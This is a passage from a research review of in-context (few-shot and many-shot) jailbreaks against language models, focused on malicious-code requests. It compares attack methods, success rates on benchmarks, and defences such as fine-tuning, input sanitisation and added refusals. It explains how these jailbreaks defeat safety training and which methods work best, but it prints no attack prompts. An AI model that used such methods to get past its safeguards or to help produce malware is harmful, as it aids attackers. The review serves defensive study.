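*Breaking the Code* (Saha, Chen et al., 2025) measured both whether models complied and whether the resulting code ran. It tested *code agents*, which are language models with tools for editing files and running commands. In one set of tasks, the agent received an empty folder and a malicious request from RMCBench. In another, it had to complete a single malicious file. In a third, it had to fill in one missing function in a malicious project with several files.

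A language model judged whether the agent had complied and whether its code was harmful. Other programs checked the syntax of the harmful code and ran it in an isolated environment. The published rates are all shares of the total number of requests, so the 27% of cases in which harmful code ran with an empty folder isn't the share of compliant answers that ran. To get that share, one has to divide by the compliance rate:

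| Files at the start | Complied, of all requests | Harmful code ran, of all requests | Harmful code ran, of those complied with |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.5% | 27.2% | 45% |
| One | 77.7% | 4.3% | 6% |
| Several | 84.0% | 31.3% | 37% |

Even with an empty folder, fewer than half of the compliant answers contained harmful code that ran. The first row appears to average seven models and the others six, so comparing the rows is slightly unfair. For the six models with results in all three sets, the first row becomes 56.2%, 28.1% and 50%.

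A model can comply with more requests for attack code and still produce working code less often. GPT-4.1 complied with 33% of requests when it started with an empty folder and 98% when it started with one file, but the share of requests that led to harmful code that ran fell from 19.4% to 7%. Judged by compliance alone, the second setting would seem three times as dangerous.

The failures with a single file came from the agent's editing tool. In about half of those runs, the tool failed at least once to find the text it was supposed to replace, and in about 11% the problem was never fixed. A better tool could raise the share of code that runs even if the model's willingness and knowledge of attacks stayed the same.

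Saha and colleagues counted a program as running if it built or launched successfully and finished without an error, but such a program might still do no damage to a real target. A working program could also fail the test if it was meant to keep running or needed something that the isolated environment lacked. The 45% is therefore only a rough estimate of the share of compliant answers that would work as attacks, and it could be too high or too low.

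### Examples that produce vulnerable code

Few-shot prompts can also lead models to write vulnerable code. *An Analysis of ChatGPT Instructions, Few-Shot Scaling, and C Code Vulnerability Generation* describes a method for finding security flaws in model-written code by using few-shot prompts aimed at a particular type of flaw. In tests on four types of flaw in Python programs, prompts with more examples of the targeted flaw uncovered more vulnerable programs.

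This harm differs from that of a jailbreak, because the person who asked for the program may not know about the flaw. The researchers also didn't measure whether examples could overcome a refusal. But the finding is further evidence that models copy features of the code in their examples, including undesirable ones.

### Whether demonstrations cause compliance with attack-code requests

None of the studies in this section isolates the effect of few-shot examples on a model's willingness to write attack code. Chen and colleagues varied the type of request, and Saha and colleagues varied the files the agent started with. Improta and colleagues varied the number of examples, but they measured accuracy rather than willingness.

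It is still reasonable to expect some effect on attack code, since demonstrations raised compliance with harmful requests in general, sometimes even on subjects they didn't cover. But the size of that effect is unknown. The low rates Franco found for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 don't establish it for current models either, because those rates combine attack code with many other subjects.

Wei and colleagues measured an 81% success rate against GPT-4, and about 45% of the compliant answers from Saha and colleagues' agents contained harmful code that ran. Multiplying these figures gives about 36%, but this doesn't estimate the chance that a few-shot jailbreak produces running malware, because the two figures come from different models, requests and judges, and the agents' prompts contained no demonstrations. The agents could also run their code and correct it, which a chat model that answers once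 can't do.

How a jailbreak's demonstrations affect competence is just as uncertain. The collapse that Improta and colleagues found with unrelated context suggests that a long prompt full of unrelated answers might make a model's code worse. If so, higher compliance would overstate the attacker's gain. But that collapse occurred in small models and may have come partly from confusion about which step to translate. A larger model might ignore the irrelevant text, or even copy useful features of it, such as the completeness of the answers.

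In a direct test, researchers would give one model the same attack-code requests with no demonstrations, with harmless coding demonstrations of equal length, and with demonstrations of compliance. They would run all the resulting code in isolation, check whether it did what was requested, and calculate the share of all requests that produced working programs. They would also need to report separate results for requests that the model already answered without demonstrations. A change in the quality of those answers would show an effect on competence, because the model was already willing to answer those requests.

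## How few-shot demonstrations compare with other jailbreak methods

Few-shot demonstrations are one of many ways to get past a model's safety training, and an attacker who fails with one method can try another. How much danger demonstrations add therefore depends on what the other methods can do and how much effort they take. Researchers have compared the methods on harmful requests in general, but much less on requests for attack code.

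### Two ways for safety training to fail

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses. (The first author is Alexander Wei. Zeming Wei led the experiments with demonstrations on GPT-4 and Llama 2.)

They call the first weakness *competing objectives*. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and these goals can conflict. A jailbreak can use a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction or continuing the text implausibly.

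The second weakness is *mismatched generalisation*. A model learns its skills from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training covers much less. It may therefore have the skills to carry out a harmful request in an unfamiliar form but lack the training to refuse it.

To test the idea, they designed new attacks around each weakness. One used instructions that made a refusal awkward to write. When they reversed those instructions, GPT-4 answered none of the harmful requests, so the extra text alone can't explain the effect. Attacks based on the two weaknesses succeeded on over 96% of the requests they tried, including all 32 adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They counted any answer on the right topic as a success, even if it was inaccurate.

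They also argue that making models larger won't fix the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from the training goals themselves and a larger model gains new skills that safety training may not cover. This argument fits Anil and colleagues' finding that larger Claude 2.0 models needed fewer demonstrations.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still uses this distinction to explain why attacks succeed. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines it by asking which kinds of language each stage of training covered, and describes the two weaknesses as a prominent hypothesis about failures that researchers still don't understand well.

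Demonstrations could exploit either weakness. A run of compliant answers sets up a pattern, and the model's objective of continuing text then conflicts with its objective of refusing harmful requests. A prompt with dozens of harmful exchanges may also be unlike anything in the safety training. The power law on harmless tasks supports the first explanation, because it suggests that the attack uses a model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. Kim and colleagues found that very long prompts weakened refusals almost regardless of content, which fits the second explanation better.

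If few-shot jailbreaks work mainly because the prompts are unfamiliar to the model, safety training on long dialogues should largely stop them, but if they work because the model's objectives conflict, the same training might only increase the number of demonstrations an attacker needs.

### Five other kinds of jailbreak

In a *role-play* jailbreak, the user asks the model to answer as a character with no restrictions. The model's training to follow instructions and stay in character then conflicts with its training to refuse, so Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt treat role-play as a case of competing objectives.

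*Rewording* changes the form of a request but keeps its meaning, for example by translating it into another language. It exploits mismatched generalisation, since the model may be able to follow a request in the new form even if its safety training never included that form.

*Gradual escalation* starts with harmless questions and moves towards a harmful one over several turns. Kumari's *Explained* gives the example of Crescendo, which, according to Microsoft, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. As in an in-context attack, the earlier answers are part of the context.

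*Optimised suffixes* are strings added to the end of a request to make a harmful answer more likely. GCG, for example, adjusts the string using information from inside the model. A suffix optimised on one model sometimes works on another.

*Automated prompt search* tries many prompts and uses the results to improve them. In PAIR and TAP, a second language model rewrites the prompt based on the target's answers. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful prompts and varies them.

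Optimised suffixes and automated search are ways of finding a jailbreak, whereas the two failure modes explain why a jailbreak works. One attack can therefore belong to several categories, as when a search produces a role-play prompt. Researchers also group the methods differently. Zeming Wei and colleagues divide other people's attacks into those that optimise a prompt and those that use a fixed template, and present demonstrations as a new approach. MalwareBench, a later benchmark of malware requests, classes their attack as a template method.

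### What each method requires

The table compares the methods in their basic forms. Individual attacks can differ.

| Method | Access | Computation | Prompt length | Needs harmful examples? | What a filter might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Control over the earlier turns, in the plain form | Little once the examples exist | Long | Yes | Harmful text in the examples |
| Role-play | Ordinary chat | Little | Usually short | No | Familiar wording, if the prompt is public |
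| Rewording | Ordinary chat | Little | Usually short | No | An unusual form of text |
| Gradual escalation | Ordinary chat | Several answers | Grows with each turn | No | The direction of the whole conversation |
| Optimised suffix | The model's internals, or those of a substitute | Heavy | Short | No | Improbable strings of characters |
| Automated search | Repeated queries, sometimes the model's internals | Many answers | Varies | No | Many similar attempts |

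When comparing results, it matters whether the attacker could control earlier turns. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt didn't let their attacker alter the message history, so their tests exclude the plain form of the in-context attack.

Zeming Wei and colleagues claim three advantages for demonstrations. An attacker can reuse one set of examples across many requests and models. New requests need no optimisation, whereas GCG and AutoDAN require hundreds of passes through a model. The examples are also in ordinary language, so a filter that looks for improbable text shouldn't easily detect them.

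The first two claims leave out some of the computation involved. Zeming Wei and colleagues made the harmful answers in their demonstrations by running GCG on Vicuna 7B, so their attack first relied on an optimised one. They could reuse the demonstrations for many later requests, but someone with only a few requests might save very little. A long prompt also takes more computation to process every time.

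The third claim applies to filters that look for harmful meaning. A prompt with twenty harmful answers gives such a filter more harmful text to detect than a single disguised request does, though whether it detects that text depends on the filter.

Few-shot demonstrations sometimes work for subjects they don't cover, so the attacker doesn't always need harmful examples on the subject of the request. But the attacker still has to get harmful text from somewhere, which the other basic methods don't require.

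### Success rates on HarmBench

Zeming Wei and colleagues compared demonstrations with these automated methods on HarmBench. They gave each model the largest number of demonstrations in their experiments that it could take, and took the other attacks' figures from HarmBench's published results. The table gives the attack success rates, leaving out a second version of GCG that never had the highest rate.

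| Model | Demonstrations | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP | PAIR | Transferred suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65% | – | – | 43% | 39% | 22% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 77% | – | – | 70% | 61% | 63% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50% | 33% | 1% | 9% | 9% | 20% |
| Vicuna 7B | 62% | 66% | 66% | 51% | 54% | 61% |
| Vicuna 13B | 65% | 67% | 66% | 55% | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen 7B | 53% | 59% | 47% | 53% | 50% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B | 69% | 70% | 72% | 63% | 53% | 65% |

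On GPT-4, demonstrations beat TAP, the best of the other methods in the table, by 22 percentage points. On Llama 2, they beat GCG by 17 points. But on each of the other four small open models, GCG or AutoDAN did better by 2 to 6 points.

In the paper, demonstrations average 59.8% across the five small models, against 58.8% for GCG. That lead comes entirely from Llama 2. Without it, demonstrations average about 62% and GCG about 66%. The Llama 2 result also conflicts with the work of Xhonneux and colleagues, who found that the plain attack failed on Llama models. If the 50% for demonstrations on Llama 2 depended on some detail of the setup, demonstrations would lose their lead on the open models.

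On GPT-4, ten demonstrations had a success rate of 32%, lower than the automated search methods TAP and PAIR, but twenty demonstrations did better than both. TAP and PAIR might also have done better with more attempts than HarmBench gave them, and the comparison doesn't give every method the same budget of text, queries or computation.

Zeming Wei and colleagues ran their own attack with HarmBench's software, default settings and judge, which is better than comparing numbers from unrelated papers. But they copied the figures for the other attacks instead of rerunning them, so a difference in the model or setup could have gone unnoticed. They had also invented the method they were testing, so they had more reason to get the best out of it than out of the others. A small lead therefore shouldn't count for much, though neither problem means the results are wrong.

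The transferred suffix is probably the fairest comparison for the demonstrations in the GPT-4 row, because researchers optimised both attacks on other models and then reused them on GPT-4. The demonstrations succeeded 65% of the time and the suffix 22%. This suggests that harmful dialogues transferred to a new model better than strings of characters did, though the two attacks used very different amounts of text.

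The models in the HarmBench table are also several generations old. Plain demonstrations later had a 0% success rate on GPT-5.4, so the table can't show which method works best on current models. It does show that, on some 2023 models, a method that needed no new optimisation for each request could compete with methods that did.

MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, plans to make such comparisons more systematic by testing attacks from every branch of a taxonomy, using code that outsiders can check and rerun. That would deal with the copied figures, but it wouldn't by itself settle how many demonstrations can fairly be compared with a given number of queries.

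### Eleven jailbreaks on malware requests

In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) introduced MalwareBench, a benchmark that tests jailbreaks on requests for malicious code. RMCBench had included few jailbreaks, so they wrote 320 new requests covering 29 kinds of malicious function. They gave these to 29 models, first unmodified and then under eleven jailbreak methods, for a total of 3,520 jailbreak prompts.

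The in-context attack by Zeming Wei and colleagues was one of the eleven. The others included role-play, several forms of rewording and prompts written by another language model.

On average, the models refused 60.93% of the plain requests and 39.92% of the jailbreak prompts. Jailbreaks therefore reduced refusals for malware requests too, by 21 points. But much of the weakness was unrelated to jailbreaking, since the models failed to refuse nearly two in five plain requests.

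The averages pool all eleven methods, so the refusal rate for demonstrations could be almost anything. If the models had refused every in-context prompt, a refusal rate of 34% across the other ten methods would still give an average of about 40%. MalwareBench shows that researchers have tried demonstrations on malware requests, but its average doesn't show how well they worked.

The paper also gives figures for two groups of models:

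| Models | Refused plain requests | Refused jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Code models | 70.56% | 51.50% |
| General models | 51.19% | 41.47% |
| Stated overall average | 60.93% | 39.92% |

The last figure can't be right if it covers the same models and answers, because an average of two groups can't be lower than both. The paper may have used different judges or different sets of answers for the two calculations. Refusals fell in both calculations, but for general models they fell by only about 10 points, half the headline drop.

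The choice of judge changed the results about as much as the jailbreaks did. In the paper's overall results, the average refusal rate across the 29 models was 45.05% with GPT-4o as judge, 40.68% with Llama 3.3 and 63.20% with GPT-4o-mini. To check the judges, three experts labelled 300 answers. GPT-4o agreed with their labels on 89.67% of the answers and GPT-4o-mini on 74%. Most of GPT-4o-mini's errors apparently came from labelling compliant answers as refusals, so its refusal rate is the least trustworthy of the three. The rates from the other two judges still differ by more than 4 points.

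Li and colleagues also scored the quality of each answer. A refusal got 0, an irrelevant answer 1, an outline without code 2, detailed steps with short and flawed code 3, and well-developed code that did what the request asked 4. The average over all answers was 1.45. The judges counted about half of the answers as refusals, so the rest averaged about 2.9, close to the score for detailed steps with short and flawed code. The scores come from language models reading the code, which is a weaker test than running it.

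MalwareBench tested OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1, which were recent when the paper came out but are now well behind the leading models. It is also one of the thirteen collections whose refusal rates Young and Moody chose not to combine.

### How much the model matters

Tests from 2026 suggest that no single ranking of methods would hold for every model. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with about 30,000 single prompts and more than 1,400 conversations in which the attacker could adapt, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). Attacks on Google's Gemini 3 Pro succeeded about 18% of the time with single prompts and 73% of the time in conversations. The success rate rose from the low single digits to nearly 25% for GPT-5.4 and to between 11% and 16% for Anthropic's Claude models.

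Some of this increase comes from giving the attacker more chances. If each of ten turns had an independent 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 26%, even if earlier turns didn't make the model more likely to comply. But the number of chances can't explain all the results, because all three Amazon Nova models resisted attacks better in conversations than on single prompts. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn attack success rate of all 15 models, at about 8%.

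Multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88% of the time with its reasoning mode off, and turning it on cut the rate roughly in half. Demonstrations weren't among the five strategies behind most of the multi-turn results, so Cisco's figures describe a different method. They show that an attacker whose plain demonstrations failed on GPT-5.4 could still have had some success by conversing with it.

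FAR.AI compared models by the cost of jailbreaking them. According to its press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It was looking for *universal jailbreaks*, which it defined as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

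| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | About $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | About $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | More than $14,200 |

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that the cost on Grok 4.5 was only $24 for cybersecurity alone. All four models were tested with the same budget and rules, so this comparison avoids much of the problem with the HarmBench one, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of demonstrations. A jailbreak that worked on 70% of requests would not count, so the zeros for the two strongest models don't mean that every request failed.

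### Severity and success rate

An attack success rate doesn't measure how much harm a jailbreak makes possible. A jailbreak might work on 90% of requests but produce only information that anyone can find with a search engine. Another might work on 5% and help an attacker find unknown vulnerabilities in important software. With enough attempts, the second could be far more dangerous.

In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, was collecting comments on a framework for rating jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards. Four scores from 0 to 3 determine a jailbreak's rating, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes:

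| Factor | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | Attack ability close to that of the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a skilled person to steer it | A novice can use it to automate an attack task |
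| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The first two factors measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. The framework adds their scores into a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how far the other scores can raise or lower it. Tom's Hardware gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to help flood a website with traffic. Criminals already sell that service, so the jailbreak gives an attacker little unless the model can do it better. A score of 0 means that ordinary security practices should deal with a flaw, not that the flaw is harmless.

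This is the first version. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on it yet. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale when it redeployed Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, that scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and also has four measures.

The severity of few-shot demonstrations under the Forum's framework varies, because capability gain depends on the model they unlock. Demonstrations often worked on the 2023 version of GPT-4, but a jailbreak of that model would probably score 0 for capability gain today, since attackers can use stronger tools. The same technique could score much higher if it worked on a leading model, even if it succeeded far less often.

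A jailbreak would also have to produce good answers to score high on capability gain. Demonstrations mainly make a model willing to use abilities it already has, so the attacker probably can't get better code than the same model would write without safeguards. The code will be worse than that if a long prompt of unrelated examples lowers its quality. Success rates on AdvBench and HarmBench don't measure capability gain, because those tests don't compare the answers with what attackers could already get elsewhere.

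Scope is a little easier to judge. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text produces prohibited answers to many different requests. Demonstrations can meet that description, as Zeming Wei and colleagues reused theirs across requests. But in experiments by Anil and colleagues, some sets of demonstrations failed on a subject they didn't cover. A score of 3 would need evidence that one set worked for two unrelated kinds of attack, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing malware.

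The attack is easier to deploy because the examples can be reused, but harder because the attacker needs control over earlier turns. An answer in a chat window also isn't an automated attack. A novice who gets code but can't make it run would still need skilled help, which would lower the score.

The discovery score depends on whether the framework counts the general technique or a particular set of demonstrations as the jailbreak. Anyone can read about the technique, which suggests a 3. Demonstrations that work on a current model could be much harder to find, and the plain version's failure on GPT-5.4 suggests that knowing the technique may not be enough. A developer rating a real incident would have to score the specific prompt and model rather than in-context attacks as a class.

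## Defences against in-context jailbreaks

A developer can train a model to resist harmful demonstrations, add protective text to its prompt, or check requests and answers with systems outside the model. Any of these can also block legitimate users, which is a particular problem in security work.

### How far training delays the attack

Anil and colleagues measured how the power law changed during ordinary safety training. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made harmful answers less likely to begin with, but demonstrations then wore down the model's resistance at the same rate as before. If $K=0$, taking logarithms turns the power law into a straight line:

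$$\ln \text{NLL}(n)=\ln C-\alpha\ln n$$

Training raised the intercept, $\ln C$, and left the slope, $-\alpha$, roughly unchanged. The team also trained models to respond harmlessly to examples of the attack, but long enough prompts still succeeded. Rylan Schaeffer, a co-author of the paper, writes on his website that this training only increased the number of demonstrations an attacker needed.

A higher intercept can still protect a model if the attack no longer fits into its context window. In the earlier example with $\alpha=0.5$ and $C=16$, the attacker needed 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens if each one takes 125. If training raised $C$ to 64, the attacker would need 4,096 demonstrations, or 512,000 tokens, which would fit into a window of a million tokens but not one of 128,000. A developer who lengthens a model's window could therefore undo the protection without changing the safety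 training. If training instead halved $\alpha$ and left $C$ at 16, the attacker would need 65,536 demonstrations, or more than 8 million tokens.

### Fine-tuning that changed the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, did change the slope. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations of the assistant either answering harmful questions or insulting the user, each ending with the answer the model should have given. To keep the model useful, they filled the rest of the set with ordinary conversations and with number puzzles that it could solve only by learning from examples.

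The researchers combined the fine-tuning with *input sanitisation*. Chat models use special tags to mark which turns come from the user and which from the assistant. A company that hosts a model can strip these tags from user input, so that an invented dialogue no longer looks like a real conversation history. The researchers assumed that attackers would replace the missing tags with made-up ones.

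The table shows how often the model gave an inappropriate answer, averaged over two language model judges. The prompts contained 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set of questions.

| Demonstrated behaviour | No defence | Tags stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, source used in training | 45% | 1% | 2% | 2.5% |
| Harmful answers, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
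| Harmful answers, third source | 21.5% | 0% | 4% | 0.5% |
| Insults, source used in training | 96.5% | 63.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Stripping the tags stopped almost all the harmful answers, but not the insults. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that this small model couldn't interpret the made-up tags. A more capable model might still recognise the invented dialogue, and sanitisation alone would then protect it less.

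The fine-tuned model resisted even when the attacker could use the real tags. On the insults, its slope went from −0.013 to 0.001, which is nearly flat. On the second and third sets of harmful questions, the slope became slightly positive, so more demonstrations made the harmful answer a little less likely. Only the first set still had a clear downward slope (−0.011).

For that set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 demonstrations, or about 32,000 tokens. This projection is rough because the slope's margin of error gives a range of about 240 to 480 demonstrations, and because the calculation assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the longest prompt they tested.

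Ackerman and Panickssery believe their fine-tuning worked better than the earlier attempt because half of their attack examples used made-up tags. Without those examples, the fine-tuned model didn't resist attacks that differed from its training set. Their explanation is plausible, but the two teams also used different models and prompt lengths. Ackerman and Panickssery give Llama 3.1 8B's context window as 8,192 tokens, whereas Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so a natural next step would be to test whether the slope stays flat when the fine-tuned model is given hundreds of demonstrations.

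Two other approaches were less useful. The researchers tried to steer the model by adding vectors to its activations, but the change was either too weak to stop the attack or strong enough to disrupt ordinary learning from examples. They also trained the model to predict the harmful answers inside the attacks, hoping it would learn to tell a fake assistant from the real one. This greatly flattened the slope, but they abandoned it because the model might have been learning the harmful behaviour too.

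### Safety training for code models

General safety training may miss harmful requests that arrive as code. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) developed a training method specifically for coding models and used it to turn Qwen2.5-32B into PurpCode-32B. They wanted the model to refuse to help with attacks and to avoid writing vulnerable code for ordinary users.

In the first stage, *rule learning*, a model receives a request and written safety rules. It works out what the user wants, checks the rules that apply, then either refuses or helps with whatever part of the task is safe. Automated checks discard bad answers, and the researchers fine-tune the model on the rest. The rules explicitly allow the model to explain security concepts, because a model that learned only prohibitions might refuse too many requests.

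In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each request and the training favours those that score best. One program checks the code for security flaws, another runs ordinary code against tests, and a language model judges whether an answer would help an attacker. A model can avoid writing vulnerable code by never writing any code, so Liu and colleagues gave full marks on the secure-coding tasks only to answers with secure code, and 0.8 to refusals.

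PurpCode-32B gave safe answers to 99.2% of the requests in a standard test of help with cyberattacks. All six models in the comparison scored between 96.8% and 99.7%, so the test hardly separates them. A harder test used conversations that student red teams had designed to break a smaller PurpCode model. On these, PurpCode-32B gave no help with attacks in 98.2% of cases, compared with 91.8% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The comparison probably understates PurpCode's advantage, since the red teams hadn't been targeting Claude.

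A controlled experiment on a model with 14 billion parameters, however, gave no sign that the training improved refusals of attack requests. The share of safe answers to these requests was 99.1% before training, 99.1% after rule learning and 96.2% after reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute the drop to chance, which is reasonable because nearly every model scores so high on this test. The training had clearer benefits for vulnerable code, where the share of secure answers on one test rose from 39.6% to 98.4%.

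PurpCode was weaker in conversations, resisting 87.8% of one kind of multi-turn attack compared with 95.1% for Claude Sonnet 4, possibly because its reinforcement learning used only single-turn requests. This weakness could also make it more vulnerable to in-context attacks, which present the model with a long dialogue. However, the main jailbreak tests used templates, automated searches and escalating conversations, and none isolated the effect of demonstrations.

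### Refusals at the start of the prompt

A developer who can't retrain a model can still defend it by changing its prompt. One such method, which Wei and colleagues called *in-context defence*, puts one or two harmful requests, each followed by a refusal, at the start of every conversation, before the user's text. The developer can usually get these refusals by asking a safety-trained model the harmful questions directly.

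The two-assistant argument suggests why so few might be enough. By the same reasoning as for the attack, refusals bring a model's expected harmfulness within $\varepsilon$ of the safe distribution's once

$$k\ \geq\ \frac{\ln 2-\ln\big(\varepsilon\,(1-\lambda)\big)}{\Delta}$$

A safety-trained model starts with a small harmful share, $\lambda$, so $1-\lambda$ is close to 1 and hardly affects the result. With $\Delta=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.01$, the right-hand side is about 3.0, compared with 7.6 for an attack on the same model. But this bound covers a prompt with refusals and no harmful demonstrations, so it doesn't apply when a prompt contains both.

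The next table shows how two refusals changed attack success rates on AdvBench. In the last two rows, the attacker optimised the attack with the defence already in place.

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred suffix | 60% → 4% | 21% → 0% | 35% → 21% | 1% → 0% |
| PAIR | 59% → 48% | 26% → 2% | 43% → 12% | 20% → 2% |
| GCG, adapted to the defence | 95% → 75% | 38% → 20% | 63% → 24% | – |
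| AutoDAN, adapted to the defence | 91% → 81% | 54% → 27% | 55% → 23% | – |

The defence did best on Vicuna, where it cut the attack's success rate from 60% to 4%, but the researchers had optimised that attack's suffix on other models without the defence. When they optimised a suffix against Vicuna with the defence in place, it still succeeded 75% of the time. Testing with a fixed attack can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it would be against an attacker who had studied it.

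The defence also had limited success against in-context attacks. With two refusals in place, the success rate on Vicuna fell from 8% to 1% for one harmful demonstration and from 45% to 36% for five. Ten harmful demonstrations still succeeded 56% of the time.

Under the two-assistant argument, two refusals should cancel two of the ten harmful demonstrations if a refusal carries as much evidence as a demonstration. Linear interpolation between Vicuna's undefended success rates at five and ten demonstrations suggests that they cancelled nearly four, since the 56% rate with two refusals corresponds to a little over six demonstrations. Most of the reduction came from the first refusal, and the second lowered the success rate by only 3 points. This estimate is crude, but it suggests that a developer who matches the attacker's demonstrations one for one can't expect each refusal to help equally.

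Wei and colleagues compared their defence with a *self-reminder*, an instruction in the system message that tells the model to be safe. The self-reminder helped less, reducing the transferred suffix's success rate on Vicuna from 60% to 39%. Other prompt changes may work far better. Schaeffer reports one case in which modifying the prompt cut the effectiveness of many-shot jailbreaking from 61% to 2%. The 61% matches the attack's success rate on deception requests with 205 demonstrations. A single case doesn't establish how well such a defence would work against attackers who adapt to it.

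### A refusal at the end

Wei and colleagues pointed out that a developer could also put the refusals after the existing conversation. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* tested this idea with a defence called SafeEnd, which adds the same short demonstration, one harmful request and a refusal, to the end of whatever the user submits. SafeEnd doesn't need access to the model's weights, so a company can use it with a model it reaches over the internet.

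The refusal's position in the prompt made a large difference. On Llama 3.1 8B, many-shot attacks using HarmBench requests succeeded 63.5% of the time without a defence. The rate was 58.0% with the refusal at the beginning of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle of the harmful demonstrations, and 4.2% with it at the end. Early refusals also had limited effect against ten harmful demonstrations on Vicuna.

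SafeEnd also reduced the many-shot success rate from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. In tests with up to 256 harmful demonstrations, success rates stayed low on all four models and were at most 4.2% on Llama. This stability is encouraging because, given the power law, one would expect a defence to weaken as the attack gets longer.

The size of the improvement on the open models is less certain. The main results give 63.5% as the undefended rate on Llama with 32 demonstrations, but the text elsewhere gives the same number as the peak, reached with 64. The main result for Qwen has a similar problem. If the true undefended rates at 32 demonstrations were lower, SafeEnd prevented fewer jailbreaks in that test than the main results suggest, although the rates with the defence would still be low.

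According to the paper, SafeEnd counters activation drift because the added refusal moves the harmful request's activations towards the region linked to refusal. That can't be quite right for the request's own tokens, because each token's activations in these models depend only on that token and earlier ones, and the refusal comes after the request. The added refusal can still change the activations at the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer, and that may be enough to make the model refuse.

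A model might also give a safe answer because it has lost track of the user's request. With SafeEnd, the last request in the prompt is the developer's, and the model has to recognise that it should answer the earlier one. The judge, Llama Guard 3, checks only whether an answer is unsafe, so it would probably count an irrelevant answer as a successful defence. Results on ordinary tasks suggest that such confusion is not widespread. For example, Llama's score on school mathematics problems fell only from 78.1 to 77.8.

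The researchers leave stronger tests with adaptive attackers to future work. These tests matter because SafeEnd uses one fixed demonstration for every model and request, and in-context defence did much worse when the attacker could optimise against it.

### Refusal examples and system prompts

Developers usually combine examples with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. Wang, Yang and colleagues tested whether the two work well together in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026). They used one system prompt that gave the model the role of a safe and helpful assistant, and another that gave it the task of providing helpful answers and refusing harmful requests. They then added either three demonstrations of refusal or three ordinary questions and answers.

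The table shows the share of safe answers to AdvBench requests under six kinds of jailbreak, before and after adding the refusals.

| Model | No defence | Role prompt | Task prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu 7B | 84.3% | 94.9% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 92.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 75.6% | 98.8% → 96.9% | 93.1% → 82.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 86.5% | 95.5% → 97.7% | 92.7% → 92.8% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.0% | 94.6% → 99.1% | 96.5% → 82.9% |
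| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode | 52.0% | 90.8% → 77.6% | 77.4% → 61.5% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The largest gain with a role prompt was 4.5 percentage points, on Qwen 7B with refusals as the examples. The largest loss with a task prompt was 21.2 points, on the same model with ordinary questions and answers as the examples. When the examples were refusals, the largest loss was 15.9 points, in Qwen3's reasoning mode.

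The evidence that adding refusals helps with role prompts is weak. The paper reports an average gain of 2.2 points with role prompts, but that average excludes the reasoning model, while the average loss of 8.7 points with task prompts includes it. With all five models included, refusals lowered safety by an average of 0.9 points with role prompts. Across all four datasets in the study, they also lowered it by an average of 0.9 points with role prompts, and by 4.0 points with task prompts, but results varied widely between models.

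Wang and colleagues' explanation also has a gap. They argue that examples draw attention away from a task prompt, whereas a role prompt benefits from being at the beginning. But both are system prompts, so both come at the beginning, and adding three examples lengthens either prompt by the same amount. The wording of the two prompts might matter more than whether they describe a role or a task. Testing several versions of each would help settle this.

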